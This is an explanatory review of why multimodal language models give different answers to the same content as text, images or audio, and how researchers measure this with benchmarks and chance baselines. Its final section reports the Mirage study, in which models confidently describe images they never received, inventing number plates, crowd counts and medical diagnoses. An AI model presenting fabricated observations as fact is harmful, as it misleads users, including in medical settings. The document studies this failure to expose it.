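# Cross-modal consistency and the mechanisms of hallucination in multimodal language models

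## How a multimodal model turns images and words into an answer

A multimodal language model takes images, and sometimes audio or video, as input alongside text. People use these models to read charts, describe photographs and answer questions about scanned pages. The models have two well-documented faults. They sometimes describe objects that are not in an image, which researchers call hallucination, and they sometimes give different answers to the same question when it is typed and when it is shown as a picture of the words.

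*Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on the same material presented as text, as an image and as a mixture of the two, and none was consistent across the formats. One problem asks how many of 54 students paint if 35 dance, 2 play badminton and the rest paint or bake, with twice as many bakers as badminton players. Subtracting the dancers and badminton players leaves 17, and 4 of those bake, so 13 paint. In a hypothetical case of inconsistency, a model answers 13 when the problem is typed but 17 when it is shown as a screenshot, because it skips the last subtraction.

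The loss of accuracy when text is shown as an image varies widely between models. *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, on grade-school maths problems. The model solved 93.56% of them when they were typed and 30.71% when the same text was shown as an image. Larger commercial models lose less accuracy, though the amount varies. On the 1,500 questions in *VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 fell from 69.5% to 57.8% when images of the questions replaced typed text, while Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview fell from 81.9% to 80.3%. Both papers call this difference in accuracy a "modality gap", but other researchers use that term for the separation of image and text representations inside a model, so "performance gap" is a clearer name for the difference in scores.

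A multimodal model can give a worse answer from a pasted screenshot than from the same words retyped, and nothing in the reply indicates this. Comparing the two inputs is close to a controlled experiment. The facts and the model's weights are the same, so the difference must arise during processing. When the answer from the image is worse, the model can often still read the image accurately. In *Cross-Modal Consistency in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4V to add up rows and columns of small tables without showing its working. It got 93% right from text and 3% right from images, but made no mistakes when asked only to transcribe the table images.

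### From screenshot to reply

First, a vision encoder, usually a vision transformer, cuts the screenshot into small patches and computes a vector, a list of numbers, for each patch. A language model cannot use these vectors directly because its input vectors represent pieces of words. A projector, which can be as simple as one matrix multiplication, converts them into visual tokens, which are vectors that represent parts of the image and take up positions in the input sequence as words do.

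The same question can take very different numbers of tokens as an image and as text. In tests by van Sprang and colleagues, InternVL3-14B used about 1,600 visual tokens for a question that took about 160 tokens as text. At the lowest resolution they tried, Qwen2.5-VL-32B used 104 visual tokens on average, compared with 142 for text.

Visual and text tokens then enter the language backbone, the transformer that produces the answer. It often has several dozen layers. At each layer, the model holds one vector, the hidden state, for every token position. Within a layer, attention heads copy information between positions, and a feed-forward block then transforms each position separately. For the model to answer 13, the heads have to carry information about "54" and "35" from the visual tokens to the position where the reply begins. Heads and feed-forward blocks add their results to the hidden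 state instead of overwriting it. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* explains that the hidden state is therefore a sum of earlier contributions, which researchers can separate to study what a particular layer or head added.

At the last position, an output layer turns the final hidden state into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula converts the logits *z* into probabilities:

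$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The number *T* is the temperature. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, and software does this when the temperature is set to 0. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a higher temperature makes those probabilities more equal.

The choice between greedy decoding and sampling matters a good deal when counting disagreements between answers. Suppose a multiple-choice version of the problem gives option A a logit of 2 and option B a logit of 1, with everything else negligible. At temperature 1, A has a probability of 73% and B has a probability of 27%. Greedy decoding returns A every time. Under sampling, two runs on the same typed question would disagree about 39% of the time, even with no image involved. Van Sprang and colleagues therefore set the temperature to 0 where they could, but GPT-5-mini didn't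 allow it.

The model appends the chosen token to the sequence and repeats the process for the next one, so early tokens affect all later ones. If a reply opens with the numerical answer, the model must do all the arithmetic in its layers before that first token, without any written working. Qwen3-VL-8B seems to have this problem when questions are presented as images. Sun and colleagues found that its replies to those questions averaged 32 characters, compared with 618 for typed questions.

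*Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers usually build these systems. They start with an existing vision encoder and language model. They first train only the connection between the two, using captioned images, and then train the system on instructions about images, often adjusting the language model as well. Because paired image and text data is far scarcer than plain text, the language model comes with strong associations about what usually goes with what. This is the language prior, meaning what the model would predict from its training and the wording alone, before the image is considered.

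Not every model follows this design exactly:

- Some replace the simple projector with a Q-Former, a module in which a set of learned query vectors collects information from the encoder's output.
- Fuyu-8B has no separately trained vision encoder and maps raw pixel patches straight into the backbone with a linear projection.
- Models in the style of DeepMind's Flamingo keep image features out of the token sequence and let extra cross-attention layers in the backbone consult them.
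- Models such as Emu3 turn an image into discrete tokens from a fixed vocabulary and predict image and text tokens in one shared space.
- Omni models add audio, with an encoder for each kind of input and, in the ones that interest consistency researchers, a shared backbone behind them.

A diagnostic that measures attention to visual tokens makes sense for most of these designs but has nothing to measure in a Flamingo-style model, so it helps to check a model's design before reusing a diagnostic on it.

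### Inaccuracy, hallucination, disagreement and conflict

Papers in this area often conflate four things that can occur separately, and inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. Bai and colleagues use "cross-modal inconsistency" to mean hallucination, where a reply does not match the image. Van Sprang and colleagues use the same phrase to mean cross-modal disagreement, where a model gives different answers to the same content in different formats.

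An inaccurate answer is a wrong one. If a model reads every number in the hobby problem correctly but answers 17 to both the typed version and the screenshot, it has made an arithmetic mistake. It hasn't invented any facts about the students, and its two answers agree. The term "hallucination" is more useful for claims about what the input contains, although on a very broad reading it covers any wrong answer, because a wrong answer is "unsupported by the input".

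A model can be consistently wrong, so a high consistency score does not show that its answers are correct. On 50 grade-school maths problems, GPT-4V scored only 40% from text and 36% from images, yet Zhang and colleagues report that its answers agreed on 92%. Their definition, read literally, counts only identical answers as agreement. At most 18 of the 46 agreements can be correct, so on that reading the model would have given the same wrong answer twice on at least 28 problems. That figure may not hold, because the results would also fit a looser count that treats two different wrong answers as agreement.

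Hallucination is output that the input does not support. Bai and colleagues divide object hallucinations into invented or misidentified objects, wrong attributes and wrong relations. Their example is a description that adds benches, a fence and clouds to a scene without them, gets the colour of some blossom wrong, and wrongly says that people are standing around a woman watching her. A hallucination can also be true. If a model is shown a photograph of one corner of a kitchen and asked which appliances the kitchen has, it may list a fridge that stands behind the photographer. The answer is accurate, but it comes from the language prior and the photograph does not support it. The model might well list the same fridge if given a written description of that corner, and the two answers would then agree.

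A model can give different answers to typed text and a screenshot of the same text without making an error. Asked to name one hobby in the class, it might answer "dancing" from the typed version and "painting" from the screenshot, both correct and supported by the source. When a question has only one right answer, however, disagreement means that at least one answer is wrong. People without an answer key can therefore use disagreement to detect errors, although it does not show which answer is wrong.

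Conflict is a property of the input. If a caption describes a blue car and the photograph shows a red one, the image and text conflict before the model produces an answer. A reply that reports both colours and says where each came from is accurate and free of hallucination, and it may be the same whatever form the caption arrives in. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) records replies that are wrong for different reasons: some copy a false description, and others fall back on common sense. Conflict can also occur together with disagreement. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) reports that, under knowledge conflict, models use a passage differently when it arrives as an image, even though they can transcribe the image almost perfectly.

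### How strong an explanation is

Explanations of these faults vary in strength, and the weakest of the three kinds relies on behaviour alone. Researchers change the input, compare the answers, and infer the cause. This can still be very informative. Sun and colleagues classified 4,195 errors and found that calculation errors made up 16.7% of errors on questions shown as images and 11.1% on typed questions, while the shares for faulty reasoning and missing knowledge barely changed. They conclude that image input suppresses step-by-step working. They then trained Qwen3-VL-8B to respond to the images with the working it had produced for the typed versions, and its score on the maths problems shown as images rose from 30.71% to 92.72%.

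That is good evidence that the missing written working matters. It is much weaker evidence of where in the model the difference arises, because the training adjusted weights throughout the backbone. Behavioural results can also conflict. Liu and colleagues blame limited perceptual robustness, partly because Qwen3-VL-8B read text better than the other model they compared closely and also had the smaller performance gap. Sun and colleagues tested the same two model families at the same size and found the opposite order, with InternVL3.5-8B steadier. Across all their models, transcription errors were only weakly correlated (0.238) with accuracy on pictured questions. The papers used different prompts and renderings, which may explain the disagreement, but neither set of scores can establish what the models compute.

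The next stronger kind of evidence is an internal correlate, something inside the model that occurs along with the fault. Researchers can find one by, for instance, training a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the model's hidden states. Van Sprang and colleagues found that models whose image and text representations are more alike also tend to answer more consistently. They suggest this similarity as a possible mechanism but leave testing whether it is a cause to future work. Similar representations might produce consistent answers, or better training might produce both.

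To show that a component or an activation causes an answer, researchers have to change it while the model runs and check whether the answer changes as the explanation predicts. A common way to do this is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another.

In *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, Cho and Park (2026) gave three omni models the same multiple-choice questions with the evidence as audio and as an image. They then examined the hidden state at the position where the model picks its option. With one probe, they found three directions in that state from which they could read the model's current answer. They removed those directions and trained a second probe on the rest of the state. It predicted whether the audio and image answers would differ, and most of its signal lay in two directions.

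Cho and Park found that shifting the hidden state along those two directions hardly changed the answers, no more than shifting it along random directions did, even though the two directions seem a likely source of the disagreement. Shifting it by a matched amount along the answer directions changed the answers substantially. Applying this shift to only one modality created disagreement where there had been none, while applying it to both mostly preserved agreement.

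The most valuable result is that a signal that predicted disagreement had almost no influence on it. That answers change when the part of the state carrying them is altered is less surprising. The experiment also shows only that misaligned answer states are enough to cause disagreement. It does not show what misaligns them without intervention, and the cause probably lies earlier in the network.

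Surveys list both cross-modal consistency and the mechanisms of hallucination as open problems. Bai and colleagues call cross-modal consistency, meaning output that matches the input, the key challenge of multimodal hallucination. They also observe that most fixes rest on patterns researchers happened to notice, such as a link between hallucination and line breaks, and that the mechanisms remain hard to understand even where benchmark scores improve. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* finds that using interpretability to reduce hallucination is less developed for multimodal models than for language models, and that causal methods in particular have had limited use. Cho and Park write that earlier work had not established the internal mechanism that leads equivalent inputs to produce different answers.

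## Measuring whether a model answers alike across modalities

Researchers have to measure how much a model's answers disagree across modalities before looking for the cause. They write each question in two or more forms that carry the same information, check that the model can read each form, then collect and compare the answers. The comparison is the most difficult step, because a model that makes many mistakes will often give contradictory answers, whatever form the questions take.

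### The definition and its first use

Zhang and colleagues gave the formal definition on which several later benchmarks build. They treat a task as a piece of data $d_a$ in modality $a$ together with a question $q$. A converter $K^q_{a,b}$ turns the data into modality $b$ and keeps everything needed to answer $q$, so the correct answer stays the same. A model $M$ is consistent between the two modalities if

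$$M(d_a, q) = M(K^q_{a,b}(d_a), q)$$

for every piece of data and every question. Nobody can test every case, so in practice researchers report a rate, the share of sampled items on which the two answers match.

It is hard to convert an item to another modality without losing information the task depends on. A transcript of an angry remark loses the tone of voice, though a screenshot of an equation keeps everything a solver needs. Zhang and colleagues limited their test to tasks where a suitable converter clearly exists, such as equations, logic puzzles, tables and reading passages, and checked each converted item by hand. They then gave GPT-4V 50 items per task and told it to answer without writing out its reasoning, since that would turn an image question into a text problem partway through.

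Consistency was lowest on the table sums, at 10%, and this score seems to count any two wrong answers as a match, even when they differ. GPT-4V solved 3% of the items from images and failed 7% from text, so it could have given the same right answer to both versions on at most 3% of items and the same wrong answer on at most 7%. If only identical answers counted, reaching 10% would have required the same wrong total from the image every time it failed on the text.

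In another task, the consistency score adds no information beyond accuracy. GPT-4V answered correctly on every reading passage given as text and on 74% of those given as images, so its consistency had to be 74%.

### REST: the same question in three forms

Van Sprang and colleagues' comparison of 15 models used a benchmark that they built for it, REST (the Render-Equivalence Stress Test), which controls for how well each model reads. They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU (general knowledge) and ARC (school science), maths word problems from GSM-Symbolic, and a set of new equation puzzles. Van Sprang and colleagues gave each model four prompts per question:

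- transcribe the image, without solving anything;
- answer from typed text;
- answer from an image of the text;
- answer from a mixture, for instance with the question as an image and the answer options typed.

The prompts for the last three tasks included an instruction to think step by step. When van Sprang and colleagues swapped the typed and pictured parts of the mixed form, results changed by 1–5%, and neither arrangement was consistently easier across models.

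The transcription prompt tests whether the model can read the question. The main scores include only questions in which the model copied every letter and digit correctly. To keep reading easy, van Sprang and colleagues also left out questions that were longer than 800 characters or contained LaTeX, and used large black type on white. Restricting the scores to perfectly transcribed questions changed average consistency by at most 1.6 percentage points for any model, so misreading explains little of the disagreement on these questions. However, a model that transcribes accurately when told to transcribe may still read less accurately when told to solve.

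### Three scores from one set of answers

Van Sprang and colleagues summarise the answers with three scores. Suppose that, out of $N$ questions, a model answers $A$ correctly in all three forms, gives the same wrong answer in all three forms to $S$, and answers $P$ correctly in some forms but not all. Then:

- The Render-Equivalence Rate, $(A+S)/N$, is the share of questions with the same answer in every form, whether right or wrong.
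- The Cross-Modality Failure Rate, $P/(A+P)$, is the share of solvable questions that the model fails in at least one form. "Solvable" means that it was right in at least one.
- Max Modal Coverage, $(A+P)/N$, is the share of questions that the model answers correctly in at least one form.

For example, a model might answer ten questions, each in three forms. It gets six right in all three forms, gives the same wrong answer to one in all three, and gets three right in only some. It answered seven questions consistently, so its Render-Equivalence Rate is 7/10, or 0.7. It got nine right in at least one form, so its Max Modal Coverage is 9/10, or 0.9. It failed three of those nine in some form, so its Cross-Modality Failure Rate is 3/9, about 0.33. If it had given three different wrong answers to the question it always got wrong, its Render-Equivalence Rate would have been 0.6 and the other two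 scores would have been the same.

Averaged over the four sets of questions, the Render-Equivalence Rate ranged from 6.6% for DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny to 90.7% for GPT-5-mini, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 90.3%. Even GPT-5-mini failed 8.7% of its solvable questions in at least one form, and Phi-4 failed 82.3%. On the maths word problems, Phi-4 solved 85.9% of questions in at least one form but only 36.7% in all three. Size alone doesn't seem to remove the inconsistency, since van Sprang and colleagues found only slightly less of it in two open models with 72 and 78 billion parameters. They tested the commercial models with built-in reasoning switched off or at its minimum, so the scores may understate how consistent those models are with reasoning on.

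Combining the three scores also shows how often a model's answers agree but are wrong. Multiplying Max Modal Coverage by one minus the Cross-Modality Failure Rate gives the share of questions the model got right in every form, and subtracting that share from the Render-Equivalence Rate leaves the shared errors. On MMLU, GPT-5-mini was right in every form on about 81% of questions and had a Render-Equivalence Rate of 85.8%, so it gave the same wrong answer throughout on roughly 5%. On the maths word problems, DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny had a Render-Equivalence Rate of 20.3% but was right in all three forms on only about 0.2% of questions, so nearly all its matching answers were failures. Some of these may be replies in an invalid format, which van Sprang and colleagues count as incorrect.

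### Is text really the better form?

Van Sprang and colleagues found that models do better from text than from images, and the difference in the pooled results is far too large to be chance (*t* = 17.7). GPT-4o-mini, for example, answered 84.4% of MMLU questions correctly from text and 77.0% from images. This may be because the models' training data already included these public questions as text.

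Van Sprang and colleagues address this by generating 150 new equation puzzles, which no model can have seen before. Each puzzle gives several clues, such as 2A + B = 15, and asks for the value of a final expression. The letters stand for whole numbers from 1 to 9, and each puzzle has one solution. All but two of the models transcribed at least 99% of the puzzles perfectly.

Nine of the 15 models scored higher on the puzzles from text and six scored higher from images, and several of the differences come to one or two puzzles. These results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that models are inherently better with text. Some models did clearly better from text. Gemma-3-4B solved 75.2% from text and 57.4% from images, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B solved 87.2% and 75.2%. Prior exposure can't explain these gaps, because the models can't have memorised the puzzles. But InternVL3-2B solved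 only 14.0% from text and 33.3% from images, so the advantage for text isn't universal.

### How much disagreement to expect anyway

Suppose a model's errors had nothing to do with modality. It would still disagree with itself, because it would make mistakes on different questions each time. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *SEAM*, worked out how often two sets of answers would match if they had the same accuracy *p* and were otherwise unrelated. With four options and errors spread evenly over the three wrong ones, the expected agreement is

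$$p^2 + \frac{(1-p)^2}{3}$$

At 50% accuracy this gives 33% agreement, and at 90% accuracy it gives 81%. A more accurate model therefore looks more consistent even if it processes text and images independently.

SEAM avoids pictures of text by taking its 3,200 questions from fields that have separate written and visual notations: chess positions as strings or boards, molecules as SMILES strings or diagrams, music as ABC notation or staves, and graphs as matrices or drawings. The 21 models tested gave the same answer to both versions of a question between 29% and 63% of the time. Tang and colleagues report that most models' agreement was much closer to the level expected by chance than to perfect. The effect of notation also differed greatly between fields. Claude Opus 4.1 answered 97.4% of graph questions correctly from the matrix and 39.4% from the drawing, while in chess many models did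 as well or slightly better with the board than with the string.

The same reasoning works for REST, with three answers instead of two. The last column below shows the Render-Equivalence Rate each model would have on MMLU if its three answers were unrelated, calculated from the accuracies van Sprang and colleagues published.

| Model | Text accuracy | Mixed accuracy | Image accuracy | Render-Equivalence Rate | Rate expected from unrelated answers |
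|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 89.3% | 86.5% | 87.8% | 85.8% | 67.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.1% | 87.3% | 85.1% | 84.5% | 67.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 83.3% | 84.1% | 83.5% | 83.3% | 58.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 61.1% | 41.5% | 32.5% | 21.5% | 9.9% |
| Phi-4 | 47.0% | 44.2% | 31.4% | 8.8% | 8.8% |

Phi-4's very low score is exactly what unrelated answers would produce. Its accuracy does fall with images, but the amount of disagreement doesn't suggest that it reliably solves a question in one form and reliably fails it in another. The stronger models give matching answers across forms far more often than chance predicts. This is still weak evidence of consistency, because easy questions are easy in every form, which alone raises agreement above chance.

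A better baseline is how often the model changes its answer when the modality stays the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite solved 73.3% of the equation puzzles in at least one form but only 13.3% in all three. If it made errors at random, at the accuracy it showed in each form, it would solve about 81% in at least one form and 7% in all three. The real figures are much closer to these than to those of a model that solves the same puzzles in every form. So the gap may not be due to modality, and three typed versions of each puzzle, with slightly different wording, might have given much the same result.

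A baseline for cross-modal disagreement needs two typed versions of each question that differ slightly in wording or layout, because at temperature 0 a model will nearly always repeat its answer to an identical question. If answers differed on 8% of questions between the two typed versions, and on 10% between typed text and images, the change of modality would account for very little of the disagreement.

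Van Sprang and colleagues don't report a baseline of this kind for REST. Other studies supply parts of one:

- Tang and colleagues changed the resolution of their images, removed the colour and turned them upside down, and accuracy moved by at most 3.1%. Accuracy can stay level while individual answers change, though, so this doesn't give the rate at which answers flip.
- *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) compares questions altered in ways typical of speech with questions altered in ways typical of typing, and seems to present both as text. On arithmetic and code, accuracy was 6–7 points lower for the speech-like versions in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. Wording alone can evidently cost as much accuracy as many models lose when they switch to images.
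- REST+, an extension of REST, has ten renderings of each question and so contains the raw material for a baseline within the image modality. The published scores combine the renderings with the text answer.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM*, tested 27 models on matched questions about common sense, encyclopaedic facts and mathematics. The models showed a preference for text and were most inconsistent on encyclopaedic facts, and inconsistency correlated with accuracy. The chance formula predicts such a correlation even when the modalities have no special effect, so the correlation alone is weak evidence about how the models work.

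### Resolution, colour and font

REST+ covers 1,085 MMLU questions. Van Sprang and colleagues rendered each one in three fonts at three resolutions, and once more in colour. GPT-5-mini's Render-Equivalence Rate was 67.6%, well below its 85.8% on MMLU in REST. Some of that drop comes from stricter scoring, since REST+ requires eleven answers to match (one to the text and ten to the renderings), while REST requires only three.

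Resolution had the clearest effect. Claude Haiku 4.5's Render-Equivalence Rate fell from 76.3% at 200 dots per inch to 53.6% at 50. Its rate of perfect transcription fell from 94.3% to 57.4% over the same range, so misreading caused much of the loss. InternVL3-14B's Render-Equivalence Rate fell only slightly, from 79.9% to 75.3%. Van Sprang and colleagues report that models were more consistent at higher resolutions even on questions they transcribed correctly.

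They also found that most models did better with coloured text than with black, with relative gains above 5% for some models in red or yellow. This is weak evidence because each question appeared in only one of six colours, so there were only about 180 questions per colour. For a model with 80% accuracy, a 5% relative gain is about seven more correct answers.

Two studies disagree about how much fonts affect accuracy. Van Sprang and colleagues found that accuracy differed by less than 2% between fonts, including a cursive one, for most models. Sun and colleagues found that the font could change accuracy by up to 47 points, with a handwriting font doing the most damage. Sun and colleagues suggest that the results differ because they measured accuracy while van Sprang and colleagues measured consistency, but van Sprang and colleagues' font result is also about accuracy. The choice of questions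 is a more likely reason. Van Sprang and colleagues checked by eye that their fonts were legible and analysed questions that the models had transcribed perfectly, which excludes most of the errors that an illegible font could cause.

When Sun and colleagues tested models on page images from scientific papers, almost all did better from the images than from text. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 51.9% to 77.3%. On Wikipedia screenshots, its accuracy fell from 97.5% to 85.5% when the instruction stayed in typed text, and to 71.7% when the instruction was also in the image. Models were less accurate on artificial renderings of both sets than on the natural pages, so a performance gap measured on plain black-on-white renderings may overstate the problem for ordinary documents.

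### Transcribing first

Van Sprang and colleagues got mixed results when they had models write out the text in an image before solving the problem, which might help a model that reads well but answers badly from images. On the equation puzzles, Qwen2.5-VL-32B improved from 75.2% to 85.2%, while InternVL3-2B dropped from 33.3% to 9.3%. But InternVL3-2B improved on the maths word problems, from 53.1% to 64.6%. GPT-4o-mini lost about five points on MMLU.

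Sun and colleagues tested two versions of the remedy. In the first, the model transcribes and solves the question in a single reply. In the second, it only transcribes, and the researchers then submit the transcript as a new typed question. On grade-school maths, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 30.7% directly from the image, 18.0% with a single reply and 94.8% with two separate steps. The two-step score was slightly above its score on the original text, so the model could clearly read the questions well enough to solve them.

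Single-reply scores can be misleading. InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B scored 0% with the single-reply version of ARC, a multiple-choice benchmark where guessing would earn about 25%. These zeros suggest that the replies contained no usable answer, for example because the model stopped after transcribing, so they don't measure reasoning. The two-step version is also unreliable for some models. GPT-5.2 scored 96.5% when answering directly from the image but 68.2% with two steps, and several models scored zero on a programming benchmark, probably because the transcripts lost the code's indentation.

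### Pictures in place of words

Most tests so far use pictures of text. *TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) instead replaces individual words in MMLU questions with pictures of the things they name. For example, a question about drawing aces from a pack might contain a picture of playing cards in place of the word "cards". The benchmark has 1,516 questions, with an average of 4.6 pictures each.

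They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to choose the words and a Gemini model to generate the pictures. They kept a question only if Gemini 2.0 Flash answered the original correctly, failed when they deleted the chosen words, and succeeded again when written captions of the pictures replaced those words. The second condition ensures that the words matter, and the third ensures that the pictures are recognisable.

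All 42 models tested did worse with pictures. The performance gap averaged 19.6 percentage points, ranging from 4.2 for Gemini 3 Flash to 47.4 for InternVL2-8B. Reasoning models, which produce a long chain of working before they answer, lost 10.1 points on average, while non-reasoning models lost 25.5. Asking non-reasoning models to think step by step didn't reliably help. The gap widened by about three points for Qwen3-VL-4B and narrowed by about as much for the 8B version. Among open non-reasoning models, ten times as much training computation was associated with a gap only 2.8 points smaller.

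In one control, adding blank white pictures to the original text changed accuracy by no more than one point, so longer input alone doesn't explain the loss. In another, replacing the pictures of objects with pictures of the written words made the gap much smaller. Most of the loss therefore comes from difficulty recognising what the pictures of objects stand for.

The benchmark is also limited as a measure of consistency because the pictures aren't perfect substitutes for words. Two annotators identified the intended concept in 92.0% and 89.2% of 213 pictures, with a 25% chance of guessing correctly. At that rate, and if errors were independent, about a third of questions would contain at least one picture that a person would misidentify out of context. The surrounding sentence will often make the meaning clear, but a gap as small as 4.2 points could come largely from ambiguous pictures.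 The filters may also favour text, since they require a correct answer to the typed version but not to the version with pictures. When Hua and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark with GPT-5-mini as the filter, nine models kept the same ranking, so the order of the models is more trustworthy than the exact size of their gaps.

Hua and colleagues also compared their results with SEAM. For the eight models in both, accuracy correlated strongly between the two benchmarks, but the size of the performance gap did not (−0.03). This small sample shows no sign that a model has a single, general "modality gap" that any benchmark will detect.

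Hua and colleagues then used the same substitution to make training data, replacing words with pictures in 116,722 user requests and leaving the replies unchanged. After they trained Qwen2-VL-7B on this data, its gap fell from 23.2 points to 16.7. Training on the same requests without pictures widened the gap to 26.8 points, so extra practice alone can't explain the improvement. In a smaller experiment with InternVL3-8B, the gap was 23.0 points after training with pictures and 30.3 in the comparison run. Accuracy with pictures was eight points higher than in the comparison run and accuracy on text was almost the same, so the smaller gap didn't come from worse results on text. However, the training data and the test were made with the same method, and the researchers warn that the benefit may not carry over to different kinds of image.

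TokenSwap is also one of the few sources on models from 2026. It includes GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude 4.6 models, and the Claude family had an average gap of 8.3 points. Sun and colleagues found GPT-5.2 almost equally accurate from text and images on grade-school maths (95.8% and 96.5%). Both studies report accuracy but not how often answers match across modalities, so a model could answer many questions correctly only from text, and a similar number only from images, and still show a small gap.

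### Sound and speech

The accuracy gap between text and speech can understate how often the modality affects whether a model answers correctly. Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, gave four open speech models the same questions as text and as audio, and all four were less accurate from audio. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 72.7% from text and 59.9% from speech on a set of reasoning problems. In an analysis of 1,000 of these problems, it got 233 right only from text and 107 right only from speech. Its accuracy on the 1,000 was 12.6 points lower from speech, but switching modality changed whether its answer was correct on 34% of them.

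The loss was concentrated in one task. When the model had to work out who was telling the truth from a chain of statements, its score fell from 89.6% to 52.0%. On navigation problems it scored 58.0% either way. Converting the speech to text with separate software raised the score on the reasoning problems to 67.4%, but lowered the score on general-knowledge questions from 70.2% to 59.2%. Hsu and colleagues point out that this comparison changes the format of the input as well as the modality, so it can't isolate the effect of transcription errors.

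*XModBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers audio, images and text together. Each of its 10,220 items has a context in one modality and four possible answers in another. The six possible arrangements of each item give 61,320 questions. A model might be given the sound of a dog barking and four pictures to choose from, or a picture of the dog and four written labels. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model tested, averaged 70.6%, compared with 91.5% for people. It scored 88.6% with an image as context and written answers, and 58.9% with audio as context and images as answers. In one case it identified a didgeridoo by name from the sound but could not pick out the picture of one.

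To compare two modalities, Wang and colleagues swap one for the other and add up the changes in accuracy. For text (T) and audio (A), with images (V) as the other half of the question, this is

$$\Delta = (\mathrm{Acc}_{V \to A} - \mathrm{Acc}_{V \to T}) + (\mathrm{Acc}_{A \to V} - \mathrm{Acc}_{T \to V})$$

where the arrow runs from context to answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score was −49. Because the formula adds two differences, the average loss from replacing text with audio is about 24 points. They also compare each arrangement with its reverse. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 8.8 points more accurate with an image as context and written answers than the other way round, and for Qwen2.5-Omni the difference was nearly 17 points.

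A recording of a bark and the words "dog barking" don't carry quite the same information, so some of this loss may come from the questions. But the same formula gives −9.5 for people, about a fifth of the model's figure, which suggests that this mismatch explains only a small part of the loss.

Researchers can't run the speech comparison directly on many leading models. *Can Foundation Models Hear What Made That Sound?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models, OpenAI's GPT-5 family, Meta's Muse Spark and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 don't accept audio. OpenAI has separate audio models, but comparing one of them with GPT-5 would change the model as well as the modality. Transcribing the speech first would test only how the model handles the transcript.

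## Checking that an answer depended on the image

A multimodal model can answer a question about an image correctly without using the image. For example, if the question is what colour the banana in a photograph is, the model can answer "yellow" from the wording alone and will usually be right. Neither a correct answer nor a confident description of the peel shows whether the model used the image.

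Training may do little to discourage this. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, compare the lowest training loss a model can reach by using the image with the lowest it can reach by ignoring it. If $Q$ is the question, $V$ the image and $A$ the answer, the difference is

$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

Here $H$ is the uncertainty that remains about the answer, first given the question alone and then given the image as well. Suppose that 95% of the bananas in the training data are yellow and 5% are green. The question alone then leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty about the colour, so using the image can reduce the loss by at most that much. If four colours were equally common, the reduction could be as large as 2 bits. Learning to use the image therefore reduces a model's loss very little when the question nearly determines the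 answer.

The basic check is to keep the wording, change the image and ask again. There are three common versions:

- **Remove the image.** This shows how well the model does from the wording alone. If the model declines to answer, the refusal usually counts as an error, which makes the model look more dependent on images than it is.
- **Replace it with a blank one.** The input still contains an image, so its format stays the same. Blank pictures do little harm in themselves, as the control run by Hua and colleagues showed.
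- **Swap it for another image**, ideally one of the same kind with a different correct answer. If the model says "yellow" for a ripe banana and "green" for an unripe one, the image affected the answer.

*Representing Visual Evidence for Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) describes a model that predicts how difficult test questions are from their text and an image of the whole question. Its typical error rose from 0.497 with the correct image to 0.945 with a blank one and 0.964 with another question's image. The model clearly depended on the image, but the image also contained the question's text and layout, so these results can't show that the model used the pictures in it.

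### Describing images that aren't there

In the Stanford preprint *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond when an image is missing and the prompt doesn't mention it. Their test, Phantom-0, has 200 open-ended questions without images, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", across 20 categories. GPT-5 judged whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. Replies that did neither counted as "mirages", their term for confident answers based on an image the model never received.

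The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas number plate as "BYR 3342" and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

A routine instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised most models' mirage rates to 90–100%. Models produced fewer mirages in the companies' chat apps than when accessed directly, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt removed most of that advantage. In a separate test, Asadi and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro that a medical image was attached and asked for a diagnosis, 200 times for each of five kinds of image. Its answers named diseases more often than normal findings, and the diseases included heart attacks and melanoma.

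Phantom-0 shows that these models often don't notice when an image is missing, which matters if an upload fails during medical use. It doesn't test whether they would ignore an image they did receive.

### How much accuracy survives without images

Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six standard benchmarks with and without the images. They divided accuracy without images by accuracy with them and called the result the mirage score. Models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average, and the averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%.

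These scores make no correction for lucky guesses. Suppose a model answers 80% of four-option questions correctly with images and 60% without. The raw ratio is 60/80, or 75%. Random guessing would get 25% right, so the share of above-chance accuracy that survives is

$$\frac{60 - 25}{80 - 25} = \frac{35}{55} \approx 64\%$$

The correction matters most when questions have few answer options. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes/no questions about medical scans. A model that scored 75% with the scans and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 67% but a corrected score of zero.

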